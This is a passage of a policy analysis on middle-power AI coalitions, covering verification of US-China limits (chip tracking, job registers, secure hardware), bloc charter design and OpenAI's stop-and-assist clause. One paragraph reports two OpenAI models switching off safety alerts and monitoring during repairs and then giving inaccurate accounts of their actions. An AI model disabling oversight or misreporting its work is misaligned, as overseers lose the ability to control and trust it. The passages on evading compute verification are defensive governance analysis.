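### The case for separate deals

Access to American models might serve most middle powers better than a bloc. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that they secure access to frontier models rather than build their own, because catching up looks very hard. It says they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy.

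The economic argument is that an AI model creates little value until someone combines it with factories, workers, expert knowledge and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit from using AI should go to the businesses that use it. Germany would then gain more from using good models in its car factories than from owning a mediocre one.

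Separate deals can also be faster. Britain's institute had access to Mythos in April, while the European Commission, negotiating for a much larger market, was still asking for it in late May. Anthropic probably valued the institute's testing skills more than the size of the EU economy. A company that has invested in a country also has a reason to lobby Washington if the US government threatens to cut off that country's access to AI.

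The obvious objection is the June order, under which Anthropic's foreign partners lost access however good their relations with the company were. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best protection is leverage over the supply chain. Forethought goes further, saying that middle powers need a credible alternative, which in practice means being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

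That threat also depends on cooperation. If the Netherlands threatened to redirect its machines alone, the United States could concentrate its pressure on one government, while Japan and South Korea might use the dispute to get better terms. Governments that compete for the same data centre may also bid against each other with cheap electricity and tax breaks. Separate deals therefore work better for a country with something scarce to offer than for one that another country could easily replace.

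Governments that secure good access separately may be richer and safer in the short term, but they will have used their leverage to get it and will have little left to ask for limits on the race to build frontier AI.

### What could hold a bloc together?

The most promising remedy is to give members something that outsiders can't have. In the worked example, suppose each member also receives a benefit of 3 from the coalition. Staying is then worth 0.5 more than leaving at every size, so all ten states join. An offer of slightly more than 0.5 could still draw one member away, but the other nine would stay. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, and almost every country eventually joined.

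Joint purchasing could give members a reason to stay in the bloc. They would negotiate one contract for models and computing power, and a larger order might bring lower prices and firmer guarantees. The EU bought Covid vaccines this way for all its members, which had agreed not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. In January 2021 it emerged that Germany had separately arranged to buy 30 million extra doses from BioNTech. The joint scheme survived, but the episode suggests that even a committed member may look for its own deal when supplies are short. A purchasing contract also can't protect members if the United States restricts exports.

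A most-favoured-member clause would oblige a company that gave one member better terms to offer them to all. To break the four-state coalition with an offer of 0.6, the company would then have to offer 0.6 to each member, or 2.4 in total. But it might respond by offering nobody a good deal. It could also hide a favour to one member in something the clause doesn't cover, such as a new research centre. And the clause would not bind Washington, which can offer tariff cuts or military help that no company could match.

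**Shared access** would mean that members pooled what they already had. Britain could pass on its institute's test results, and members with spare computing power could reserve some for a partner that had lost its supplier. The bloc might also keep a reserve model of its own. But companies may forbid customers to share access, for security reasons. A safety coalition would also want to publish many of its test results for everyone to use, so outsiders would get them without joining.

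**Exit costs** are more useful after a bloc has formed than when it is recruiting. If each state paid a deposit of 3 that it lost on leaving, a member of the ten-state coalition would gain 6 by leaving and 6.5 by staying. But a deposit gives outsiders no reason to join. A state outside the four-member coalition would still gain 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, and the risk of losing a deposit might deter it further.

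Deposits also have to be large enough to deter members from leaving. Britain left the European Union despite a settlement of tens of billions of pounds and years of difficult negotiations. Members under American pressure would compare the deposit with their whole trade relationship with the United States. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went there in 2024, and no deposit a bloc could realistically ask for would outweigh a serious threat to that trade.

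## Could middle powers verify or broker limits between the United States and China?

The United States and China might each accept a limit on AI if it could be sure that the other was keeping to it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, there is a wide range of cases in which a state pauses only if it trusts its rival to pause too. Verification, meaning the ways in which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, could supply some of that trust. Middle powers could help in three ways:

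- A host gives the two sides somewhere to meet, and may mediate by carrying messages and suggesting compromises.
- A technical supplier develops and tests methods for checking an agreement.
- An inspector visits sites and reports findings that both sides accept.

Hosting talks is the easiest role for middle powers. Finland and Austria, both neutral at the time, took turns hosting the SALT talks, but the United States and the Soviet Union decided what went into the agreements. Middle powers also tried the two harder roles, brokering and verifying limits, during the Cold War, with very different results.

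### Six governments offer to monitor a test halt

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the nuclear powers to stop testing and building nuclear weapons. Their campaign became known as the Six Nation Initiative. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It cited doubts about verification, but also said that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence.

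The six leaders tried to remove the first objection by offering to monitor a halt themselves. At a meeting in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, they proposed putting temporary monitoring stations at the American and Soviet test sites and sharing the data with both governments. Gorbachev welcomed the offer, but Reagan did not take it up, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Foreign monitoring was possible at the time. In July 1986, scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Six Nation Initiative failed because Washington wanted to keep testing regardless of any offer of monitoring.

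### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden had more success with a less ambitious idea. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which studied how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing seismic data. Although there was no general test ban to verify, the group worked for twenty years, mostly under a Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, and ran three international trials of a shared monitoring system.

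When negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, diplomats therefore had a tested design for the seismic part of the monitoring network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Most of the network is running anyway, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

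Norway contributed NORSAR, an array of seismic instruments spread over a wide area. Scientists combine the instruments' signals to filter out noise and locate the source of a tremor. Norway, a NATO member, built the array under a 1968 agreement with the United States, which helped pay for it. Soviet experts still worked alongside Norwegian ones in Geneva, and Norwegian arrays are now part of the treaty's network.

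### The Korean armistice commission

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces. They could replace worn-out weapons one for one, but only through ten named ports and towns, five in the North and five in the South. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission sent teams to watch these places.

The US-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members of the commission, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country had not fought in Korea. The commission had no fifth member to break a tie, so the Polish and Czechoslovak members could block investigations that the Swedes and Swiss wanted. The UN Command accused North Korea of bringing in combat aircraft out of inspectors' sight. South Korea's government regarded the communist inspectors as spies, and crowds demonstrated outside the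 inspection teams' compounds.

In June 1956, after less than three years of port inspections, the UN Command made the teams leave the southern ports, and the inspections in the North ended too. A year later, the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. Swedish and Swiss officers are still stationed on the border.

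### Why the technical work lasted longer

The seismologists asked very little of governments. A country could send experts to Geneva without promising to stop testing, and an instrument in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission. Other governments did not have to trust the Norwegians, because they could analyse the recordings themselves and compare them with recordings from elsewhere. The test-ban organisation still works this way, distributing data and leaving each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

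The Korean inspectors needed permission to go anywhere, and reporting their findings meant accusing somebody. A better voting rule would have prevented tied votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, any member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But no rule would have saved the Korean inspections once both armies wanted to bring in new weapons.

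The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years, which shows that outside inspection can last. But the agency works mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers support it because they want those countries to stay that way. Governments can also bar individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the agency's most experienced ones. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles under the INF Treaty, they inspected each other. American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

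### How to locate AI chips

Foreign seismic stations can't detect an AI training run the way they detect underground nuclear tests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine other ways the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They recommend tracking chips, which few factories can make at an advanced level, rather than searching for secret data centres. Those data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

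Inspectors could start by visiting each declared data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. A more advanced method would locate each chip by having it answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret digital key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place.

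### How to confirm what the chips are doing

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Its operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors would check enough of the entries to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

The amount of checking required depends heavily on the limit. The next table is based on a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

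| Limit on one training run | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's chip-hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 0.7 million | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 6.9 million | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ calculations | 69 million | 8% |

If training runs were limited to 10²⁴ operations, inspectors who had accounted for 99.9% of the year's computing would still have missed enough for a forbidden run. A higher limit is much easier to check but allows more capable models.

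Inspectors could test the register by rerunning a sample of the jobs and checking whether the results matched. Inspectors could also try to tell training from other work by measuring power consumption, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a government determined to cheat. They think limits on the connections between chips are more promising. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text needed to serve customers, but not the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange while training a large model.

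### How to protect secrets

An inspector who can check a developer's work can often copy it, because rerunning a job requires the developer's code and data. A rival's armed forces could also learn something useful from a chip count. Scher and Thiergart call the obvious solution, a secure data centre that both governments trust, "a tall order".

Hardware could reduce how much the inspectors see. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. A casing would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Tests of a model's abilities could use a protected mode that some Nvidia chips already offer, running only code approved by both sides. That mode may not withstand an attack by a major government.

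Middle powers have worked on a similar problem before. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier" for checking that a sealed container held a nuclear warhead. The device measured the contents but showed the inspector only a red or green light, so a country without nuclear weapons could take part in inspections without learning how to build them.

Most methods for verifying limits on AI still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so two willing governments could start sooner. But when the technology is less mature, each side has to expose more secrets, and the inspector's nationality matters more.

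### Which tasks could a third country do?

| Task | What third countries could do | What the United States and China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Provide a venue and suggest compromises | The choice of host and the agenda |
| Monitoring devices | Design and test them in public | The right to take them apart and look for hidden access |
| New chips | Count chips, memory and machines made in their own factories | Access to factories in China and the United States |
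| Declared data centres | Count chips and look after seals and cameras | Inspections by their own experts |
| Repeating sample jobs | House a shared data centre | Control over code and data |
| Secret sites | Pass on export records and reports from whistleblowers | Spies and satellites |
| Suspected cheating | Publish a technical finding | The verdict and the response |

Third countries have most to offer where they already control part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could record sales of chipmaking machines and memory without asking either superpower to admit inspectors. Those records would cover much of the supply of advanced chips, but not chips that China makes with its own equipment.

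Middle powers would be least useful for finding secret sites. Neither superpower would rely on Swiss or Singaporean intelligence to find a hidden cluster of chips, or want to reveal its own sources to foreign inspectors.

### MIRI's draft and the case against intermediaries

In a draft agreement from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Scher and colleagues give other countries a small part. They propose an Executive Council that would begin with just the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both countries would also gather their own evidence. Countries with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent.

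The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A thousand such groups could do it in under two days if they worked together without losing any speed, which is why the people who design these systems worry about even small groups of chips.

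Such strict rules would require inspectors to see almost everything, and the Pentagon and the Chinese army seem unlikely to leave that to a country like Norway. Each would also want to act on its own evidence if it thought the other was close to superintelligence. The draft treats other countries mainly as possible competitors to bring under control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, China's best company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the limits were not enforced elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

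This account of who would hold power in such an agreement is persuasive, but it understates the value of findings from outside inspectors. When an American agency accuses China of cheating, other governments may suspect that Washington wants an excuse to leave the deal. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq although UN inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspectors did not prevent the war, but their reports gave France and Germany good grounds for opposing it. An AI agreement that relied on other countries to enforce sanctions would need evidence that those countries believed.

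Scher also co-wrote the earlier study of the verification methods, so the draft is not independent support for them. Both works assume that governments already want an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments are talking directly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session was in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

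At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also argued against the kind of openness that inspections require, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

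An incident channel needs much less openness. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if an AI agent broke into the other country's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could show that the attack was not deliberate. Experts from a third country could help by examining the computer records if both governments agreed in advance to hand over those records.

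Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi and President Biden had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, but little further cooperation followed.

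Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The phrase "the two of us" leaves little room for a third party. Meanwhile, relations over chips were getting worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

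The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful, but it would not in itself limit what either side develops. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

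A neutral inspector therefore has nothing to inspect yet. A technical supplier can start earlier, as the Group of Scientific Experts did when it began work eighteen years before negotiations on the test-ban treaty. There may be less time with AI, but a shared definition of an incident or a monitoring device that both sides had examined would shorten any later negotiation.

### Would Beijing trust an American ally?

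China is willing to discuss AI with American allies. On 25 November its foreign minister, Wang Yi, met his Dutch counterpart in Beijing, and they issued a joint statement supporting international cooperation on AI and multilateral rules for its military use, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. They did so a year after the dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, while the Netherlands was still keeping ASML's best machines from China. But it would be much harder for China to let Dutch inspectors into a data centre than to agree that the UN should play a part.

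China would have good reason to reject middle powers as inspectors. Many candidates for the bloc belong to Pax Silica, and some have promised to help protect sensitive technology. Britain, Canada and Australia also share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, so China would have to assume that anything their inspectors saw could reach the US government. British testers may be among the most experienced, but Britain's AI Security Institute would look even less independent because it depends on American goodwill for access to American models.

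NORSAR shows that an ally of one side can still contribute to verification if the other side doesn't have to trust it. Canadian or British researchers could publish a design for a chip-monitoring device, and Chinese engineers could build and test their own copies, so China might use the design even if it distrusted the designers.

The two superpowers also disagree about who should govern AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, as Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported. The institution that the Call for Control asks UN members to explore would therefore face an American objection.

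### Singapore or Switzerland?

Singapore is on good terms with both governments. It hosted Trump's meeting with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But Singapore has also joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Joining WAICO, China's AI organisation, might make it look more balanced to Beijing but less reliable to Washington, which has told its partners not to take part in competing initiatives.

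Switzerland has fewer such ties. It hosted the first formal US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It also has long experience of neutral duties, including in Korea. But a country's neutrality lasts only as long as both sides recognise it. After Switzerland adopted EU sanctions against Russia in 2022, Moscow refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, saying it was no longer neutral. A conflict over Taiwan could put Switzerland in the same position with China, perhaps when the inspections mattered most.

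Switzerland looks like the better inspector, and Singapore looks like a good place for technical meetings. Either would do better as part of a mixed team than alone, but if each superpower nominated friendly countries, the team could repeat the tied votes in Korea. Inspections would have to go ahead automatically, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both governments would have to receive the raw measurements even if the inspectors disagreed about how to interpret them.

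### Would building frontier models rule a bloc out?

A bloc that built frontier models would probably lose any chance of acting as an inspector. Its inspectors could learn how OpenAI or DeepSeek trained its models, even without trying to, and its own developers could gain if an inspection report stopped a rival's training run. The IAEA employs citizens of nuclear powers, but they work for the agency, not their governments. A bloc could try a similar separation by funding an independent inspectorate, though both superpowers would still know that the bloc funded it.

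Hosting would be less of a problem, since a host learns few secrets. The bloc could also keep supplying methods if it published them in full. Some experience of training models would help, because people who have never managed a large training run may not know how to disguise one, but that experience need not come from the frontier. In 2025 Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model well behind the leading ones. Building it gave Switzerland relevant skills without making it a rival.

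A bloc at the frontier would also have to admit inspectors to its own data centres. In return, it might get a seat on a body like the Executive Council proposed by MIRI, where it could argue for stricter or looser limits. That seat could matter more to its members than a reputation for neutrality, but the bloc would then be a party to the agreement, and the United States and China would need someone else to verify compliance.

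## Which design choices push a bloc towards racing or restraint?

A bloc's founders would need to decide in its charter what the bloc builds, who may use the results and who can stop the work. A limit on capability and penalties for leaving would cover only part of this. Most of the remaining choices reduce one danger but increase another.

### Merging developers or adding one

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two nearly opposite projects. One would combine the existing frontier developers, and the other would build a new laboratory alongside them.

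In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that companies and countries should pool their resources in one civilian project that would become the world leader. He says companies of similar ability would find it hard to slow down, but a single project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, because even a small rival that ignored safety completely would be too far behind to win.

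Under his plan, the members would first build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could steal a model. They would then work together on safety and agree on how to proceed before combining their computing power and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human intelligence. Members could join gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%.

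The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this plan if the right teams merge. When *m* and *e* are both 1 and all capabilities are public, three teams face an average disaster risk of 75%. If the top two merge and keep the better one's capability, their nearest rival is the team that was third, so the average lead doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the second and third teams merge instead, the lead stays at 0.25, or shrinks if the merger makes them stronger.

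The leading developers are all American or Chinese, so a middle-power bloc could only carry out the less useful kind of merger, between trailing companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Brundage says the United States would have to be involved early and should ideally lead, so his argument gives little support to a bloc without it.

Brundage expects even the better merger to speed up AI at first, since each company knows methods that the others don't. He also accepts that developers outside the project would limit how long it could slow down, and says that the question of including China can't be put off for long.

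Competition law is another obstacle. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. A full merger would probably need special permission from governments.

The Centre for Future Generations wants a new laboratory controlled by European states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki say it would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies. Each superchip contains two AI processors, so the laboratory would need about 400,000 processors, compared with the 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate.

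Reddel and Pataki say the laboratory would avoid many dangers of competition because it would serve society rather than shareholders. But they call it what might be the EU's "last chance to catch up". Public ownership would remove the pressure from investors, but a laboratory founded to catch up would still be under pressure to move quickly.

A bloc founded to promote safety could still intensify the race, as Anthropic may have done. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a strong emphasis on safety, and it became OpenAI's closest rival. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without that rivalry. Nobody can test that claim, but it is at least plausible.

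### Should the bloc publish its weights?

CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results public. An AI laboratory under the same rule would have to release models that anyone could copy and alter.

If only the bloc published, there would be little of the slowdown that Gan finds when every company publishes. The bloc's free model would reduce the profit from any system no better than it, but OpenAI and Google could still earn a great deal from better systems and would have one more reason to stay ahead.

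Brundage suggests several levels of access. Outsiders could use the best model over the internet, within usage limits. Secure data centres in other countries could run weaker models, and anyone could download the weakest. He regards open release as the most generous form of access and the riskiest.

Remote access might encourage restraint more than published weights would. Roussel and colleagues found that a state accepts a moratorium more readily if the loser of the race keeps some of the winner's benefits, and remote access could provide these without spreading the model itself. But the bloc could switch off the access, so a government in Nairobi might see little difference between depending on Brussels and depending on Washington.

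A charter could allow the bloc to publish a model's weights only if another developer had already released an equally capable model, including at tasks such as hacking. The bloc would then add almost nothing to the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also give up any chance of leading in open models, which some members might want most.

Secrecy about methods involves a similar trade-off. Brundage suggests dividing the project's technical secrets among separate teams, so that one leak would not let an outsider copy everything. But if few people can see the whole project, outsiders will find it harder to believe what its leaders say about safety.

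### Should armed forces be allowed to use the models?

CERN's convention also rules out work for military purposes. A similar rule would make an AI bloc less frightening to China and easier for neutral countries to join. Brundage defines his project as civilian, but he calls military use one of the hardest parts of the plan and says he is unsure about it. He raises the possibility of allowing defensive work and sharing the results widely, so that no region gains an offensive advantage.

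A defensive exception would be hard to police, because the same search for software flaws serves both defence and attack. A civilian label might not reassure other governments either. Galileo was officially a civilian system, and the Pentagon still objected to its restricted signal.

A ban on military use could also send that work elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). If a bloc excluded armed forces, its members' defence ministries could likewise buy American models, or start a second project with fewer rules and less outside scrutiny.

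Admitting militaries to the bloc would bring in defence budgets and people who know how to guard secrets. A project on the scale of Leicht's would struggle to find $500 billion without that money. But once armies relied on the models, members would find a pause much harder to accept, and Beijing would have good reason to treat the bloc as part of a military alliance. The case for excluding militaries is stronger for a follower bloc or a standards coalition, which needs much less money.

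### Joining an American-led project

A bloc could also give up the idea of standing apart and join an American-led partnership. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University ranks such a partnership against a private and a national project on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private project | National project | Allied project |
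|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a hostile race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. His reasoning is mostly sensible. The partners would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could have a clear lead over China and less need to hurry. China might also fear a surprise attack less, because the American president would have trouble persuading a dozen allies to join one in secret. A joint project would also have to tell its partners the timing and size of upcoming training runs, and could pass some of that information to China.

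The allies would have little formal power, however. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting them. The chips would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, an aircraft that allies helped pay for but which gave the United States first access to the most advanced capabilities. Allies who disagreed could threaten to leave, but they would have to leave behind the data centres they had helped pay for, so the threat would weaken as the project grew.

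Middle powers would have the most bargaining power before they joined an American-led project. Belfield describes an alternative they could threaten to pursue, a joint project without the United States that would use Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this very much a second-best option and doubts that Japan and South Korea would risk losing American military protection for it. He wrote in September 2024, before the United States cut its allies off from American models, so they may now trust an American-led project less.

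The effect on the race depends largely on how China would respond to a single, stronger opponent. Belfield thinks a state that can't win can either accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or worse. Allies could make negotiation more likely by insisting on it as a condition of joining. A right to halt training would be an even more valuable condition.

### Who can halt training?

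The Centre for Future Generations' plan has two independent expert boards, one to keep the laboratory to its mission and another to oversee the scaling and deployment of models. Both would advise publicly, but the member countries would have the final say, so governments that had just spent billions of euros could overrule experts who advised them to stop.

The members would also need a voting rule. Imagine twelve countries that vote at each stage of a training run. Each has a 5% chance of voting to stop a safe run, perhaps under pressure from Washington, and a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous one. If they decide independently, the rule makes a large difference:

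| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a safe run | Chance of halting a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 2% | 92% |
| 7 | Almost zero | 16% |

In this invented example, the best rule lets a small minority of members block the project. Giving every member a veto would make the project almost unworkable, and requiring a simple majority to block it would miss most of the dangers. Any real rule would work less well because governments would not decide independently. The same American threat or budget crisis could sway several of them at once.

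Brundage warns that a country or company with a secret project might vote to halt just to delay the others while it caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people, who would have no stake in a rival project.

The charter would also need a rule for when the evidence is unclear. Belfield proposes that developers should eventually have to present a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe before they begin it, much as nuclear power station operators do. Developers with only weak evidence of safety could not start training. If critics had to prove danger instead, a run could go ahead whenever the evidence of danger was weak, and a bloc that was behind would be tempted to choose this rule. Brundage wants a public debate about how much risk to accept, and gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example. That threshold would be hard to apply because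 nobody can yet measure the risk so precisely.

Outside experts could supply some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four organisations, including the testing group METR, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. A bloc could invite the same groups, but it would still need a rule about who must act on their findings.

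Monitoring can fail too. OpenAI disclosed that in October two of its models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). A careful charter would therefore require a halt whenever monitoring failed, even without proof of harm.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

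A charter can also set conditions under which a developer must stop competing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

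The wording left nearly everything to OpenAI's own judgement. The charter didn't say who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or who would estimate its chances. Those chances also depend on unreleased work, which a rival would be unlikely to show a competitor before the two had a deal. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, which gave it a lasting reason to think it should not stop yet.

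For some years OpenAI treated the promise in its charter as important. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out a new list of principles in *Our principles* that left out the promise, though the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. He wrote that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That is a much weaker commitment, because it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

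OpenAI is not known to have acted on the clause. Anthropic would have been the obvious candidate, since it was founded on safety and its models compete with OpenAI's. The two companies came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, after dismissing Altman, reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined. In October 2026, Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI must not fall behind competitors such as Anthropic. Huxiu attributes this account to two people briefed on the meeting and notes that it is not official strategy.

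A bloc could write a firmer clause by naming an independent panel to judge the rival, tying the trigger to test results, and saying in advance which training runs would stop and which staff and chips would go to the other project. But a bloc that starts years behind has a problem that OpenAI didn't have in 2018. The clause might require the bloc to give up almost at once if it judged a leading American developer to be safe enough, and would never apply if it judged that none was.

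Assistance could also make the race worse. Handing over the bloc's chips and researchers would remove a competitor but speed up the leader, and Beijing would see American allies strengthening an American company. Promising only to stop competing, without assisting the leader, would avoid this, though the members would get less for their money.

### Is it better to build or to inspect?

Some advocates of AI limits think middle powers should work towards an AI equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, rather than a CERN for AI. They argue that a new public laboratory would remain behind the leaders and do little for safety. Merging all the leading companies during a pause would help much more, they say, but the companies would almost certainly refuse. They see the main obstacles to safety as a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research would not solve. They therefore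 want governments to agree on red lines first and then create inspectors to check compliance.

The case for an inspectorate over a laboratory is strongest on cost. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, while the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would cost at least €10 billion a year. An inspectorate also doesn't add a competitor to the race.

The argument for agreeing on red lines before training inspectors is less convincing. Supporters cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments tightened after agreeing on the first limits. But the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps to enforce. A bloc could also train inspectors first, much as the seismologists in Geneva prepared for a test ban.

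Advocates of a laboratory can also reply that inspectors need to know what to look for. Brundage argues that nobody yet knows how to keep AI aligned with human values as it becomes more intelligent, so more research is necessary. This objection applies to rules about how a model behaves, but less to a limit on computing power, which inspectors could check without understanding the model. Consent is a harder problem for an inspectorate, because a bloc can fund a laboratory on its own but can't inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek without permission.

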